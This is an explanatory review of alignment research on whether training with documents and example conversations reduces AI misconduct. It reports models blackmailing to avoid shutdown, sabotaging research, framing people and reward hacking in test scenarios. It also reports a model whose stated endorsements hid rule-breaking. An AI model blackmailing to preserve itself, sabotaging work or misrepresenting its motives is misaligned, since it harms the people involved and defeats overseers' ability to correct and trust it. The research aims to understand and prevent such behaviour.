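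Training on example conversations was also more efficient than training on documents. In a separate experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, misconduct averaged 22% across tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives carefully reasoned advice. Training on three million tokens of these reduced misconduct to about 1%. Examples of the assistant itself resisting temptation achieved the same result with about 85 million tokens.

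### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail. Its safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. The rest of post-training, which teaches skills such as coding, might have had a harmful side effect. Or safety training might not have covered situations like this one, in which case the model would rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

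Anthropic now thinks a gap in Claude 4's safety training is largely responsible for the blackmail. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail test it could send emails. Anthropic suggests that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

Several results support this. When Anthropic ran a small version of its alignment training on another model, misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off, as one would expect if the training did not cover such situations. Anthropic also found that models improved faster on the tests when the safety conversations described tools, even though the models never needed to use them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar pattern in work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which standard training made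 a model safe in conversation but left it misaligned on agentic tasks.

In a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research, the model also behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, and the model relied on other expectations when it played a different AI. The rate of sabotage was still quite high under the name Claude, so the change of character explains only part of the misconduct.

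Anthropic's case against the other two explanations is weaker. It argues that if post-training had caused the misconduct, more reinforcement learning should have made it worse, but the models' behaviour improved. That reinforcement learning trained only harmless behaviour, however, so the experiment cannot rule out that reinforcement learning on coding and other difficult tasks contributed to the blackmail. The AI Futures Project's argument about a learned drive to succeed would suggest that it did.

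### The claim that science fiction was to blame

Many news reports gave a simpler explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) said Claude had done what the stories predicted. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) attributed a similar view to Anthropic.

The strong wording is Anthropic's own. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company's post on X, which named the original source of the behavior as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In its more cautious technical account, Anthropic says only that the model most likely learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

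No experiment has tested whether fiction caused the blackmail. That would require training one model with stories about hostile AI and another without them, then comparing how often each resorts to blackmail. Anthropic instead took models already trained on such stories and trained them further on stories about well-behaved AI. The improvement shows that stories can help, but not that the earlier ones caused the blackmail.

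OpenAI's blackmail test gives some evidence against the claim. The model trained on 230,000 documents about misaligned AIs did at least as well as the model trained on none. If stories of bad AI cause blackmail, adding so many should have made the result worse. However, the documents were not all fiction, and OpenAI's model and training differed from Anthropic's.

The test itself also pushes models towards blackmail. In an example Anthropic published, the model had the goal of serving American interests. It reasoned that it could not do so if it was shut down, and that it could use the affair to prevent the shutdown. A model could reach this conclusion from the goal and the emails, or learn the tactic from stories about people. The Next Web notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail as often as Claude Opus 4, and that GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. These similar rates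 could come from similar training text, or equally from a scenario that offers few other ways to avoid a shutdown.

The Next Web also gets the remedy wrong. It attributes the perfect scores of every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 to stories about AI characters in the same kind of predicament. But Anthropic's stories were not about such predicaments, and it trained Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test, so that model's perfect score is weak evidence of the stories' effect. The article does warn that 96% is not a real-world rate and that Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete.

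The evidence supports only the claim that the pretrained model was inclined to continue the scenario with blackmail and that safety training had not covered such situations. It remains unknown how much of this inclination came from fiction about AI.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Documents | Later training | Main tests | Effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Haiku base model | 92–150 million tokens | Examples or reinforcement learning for helpful, harmless replies | Tasks that tempt a model to cheat | Small |
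| *Alignment Pretraining* | 6.9 billion parameters | 0.5–5.5 billion tokens | Examples and preferences, including some safety data | Two-option questions | Large for aligned documents, mixed for misaligned ones |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | 340 million tokens | Reasoning training without safety training | Questions, conversation, agents | Clear only on the questions |
| Anthropic | Haiku- and Sonnet-sized | Up to 350 million tokens | Example conversations, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Fictional dilemmas for agents | Large |

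OpenAI and Anthropic used similar amounts of text, so the amount does not explain their disagreement. The content of the documents may matter more. OpenAI's documents are about many different AI characters facing particular choices, and a model has to infer that their behaviour applies to itself. Anthropic's documents describe one named character, Claude, which post-training then develops, and explain why it behaves as it does. Hu and colleagues' documents also describe Claude by name.

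Stories did not help in every study. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and 346 million tokens of stories about another virtuous character. Both were much less effective than documents about the high-stakes choices in the test. They suggest that much of a story is plot and scenery, and that small models may be unable to apply lessons from everyday situations to dangerous ones. Anthropic's models were more capable, and many of its stories described how the characters reached their decisions.

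It also matters whether later training supports or contradicts what the documents taught. Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using an invented job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AI systems that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fit either motive.

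When the two motives later conflicted, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by cases where the AI chose the cheapest crew against the rules. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. When asked, it endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did, so a developer who relied on its answers would have missed the change.

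These results help reconcile the four studies. Expectations a model picks up from documents can guide it when later training doesn't settle its motives, but a few contrary examples may override them. Anthropic's reinforcement learning supported its documents, and their effect lasted. Hu and colleagues' post-training opposed the documents about a cheating Claude and removed most of their effect. The safety data in *Alignment Pretraining* barely covered the choices in its test, which may be why the documents added late still made a difference.

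The type of later training also matters. With a different model, Baines and colleagues found that the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 percentage points after supervised training on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. OpenAI's models had a lot of reinforcement learning, which could partly explain why their documents had so little effect on agents.

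Training on documents may also work better for teaching a model something new than for changing what it already believes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 200 million tokens presenting reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat, which often makes a model misbehave more broadly. They had hoped the documents would prevent this, but the model became more misaligned (scoring 0.37 to 0.55) than models that had learned to cheat without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

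In models that had not read the documents, a short instruction during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable there did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Documents could also link cheating to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations but do not easily override old ones. Anthropic's documents may have worked partly because they taught the model about a constitution it had not read before.

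Some of the disagreement may come from details of training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues used 300 million tokens of documents to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a special quarantine mode. They then trained it to give dangerous advice in that mode. Outside that mode, a 120-billion-parameter model was misaligned in 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a model that had not read the documents. But the method did not work reliably in 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family, so a single result does not reliably predict what another developer would find.

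Researchers also disagree about when to add the documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding them at the end worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, and adding them at the end doesn't require training a new model from scratch. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found an advantage in starting early. They inserted short moral reflections, written in the voice of the future assistant, into about 10% of the documents that a three-billion-parameter model read. The finished assistant made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the reflections appeared from the start of pretraining, but not when they appeared only at the end. Adding them at the end still made it better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers.

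On these dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. If this trend holds at the scale of leading models, developers could not get the full benefit by adding documents after pretraining. But Minder and colleagues trained their models only on example conversations after pretraining. They did not test whether values learned early would survive the reinforcement learning used to train current agents, or contrary examples like those that overrode the charter.
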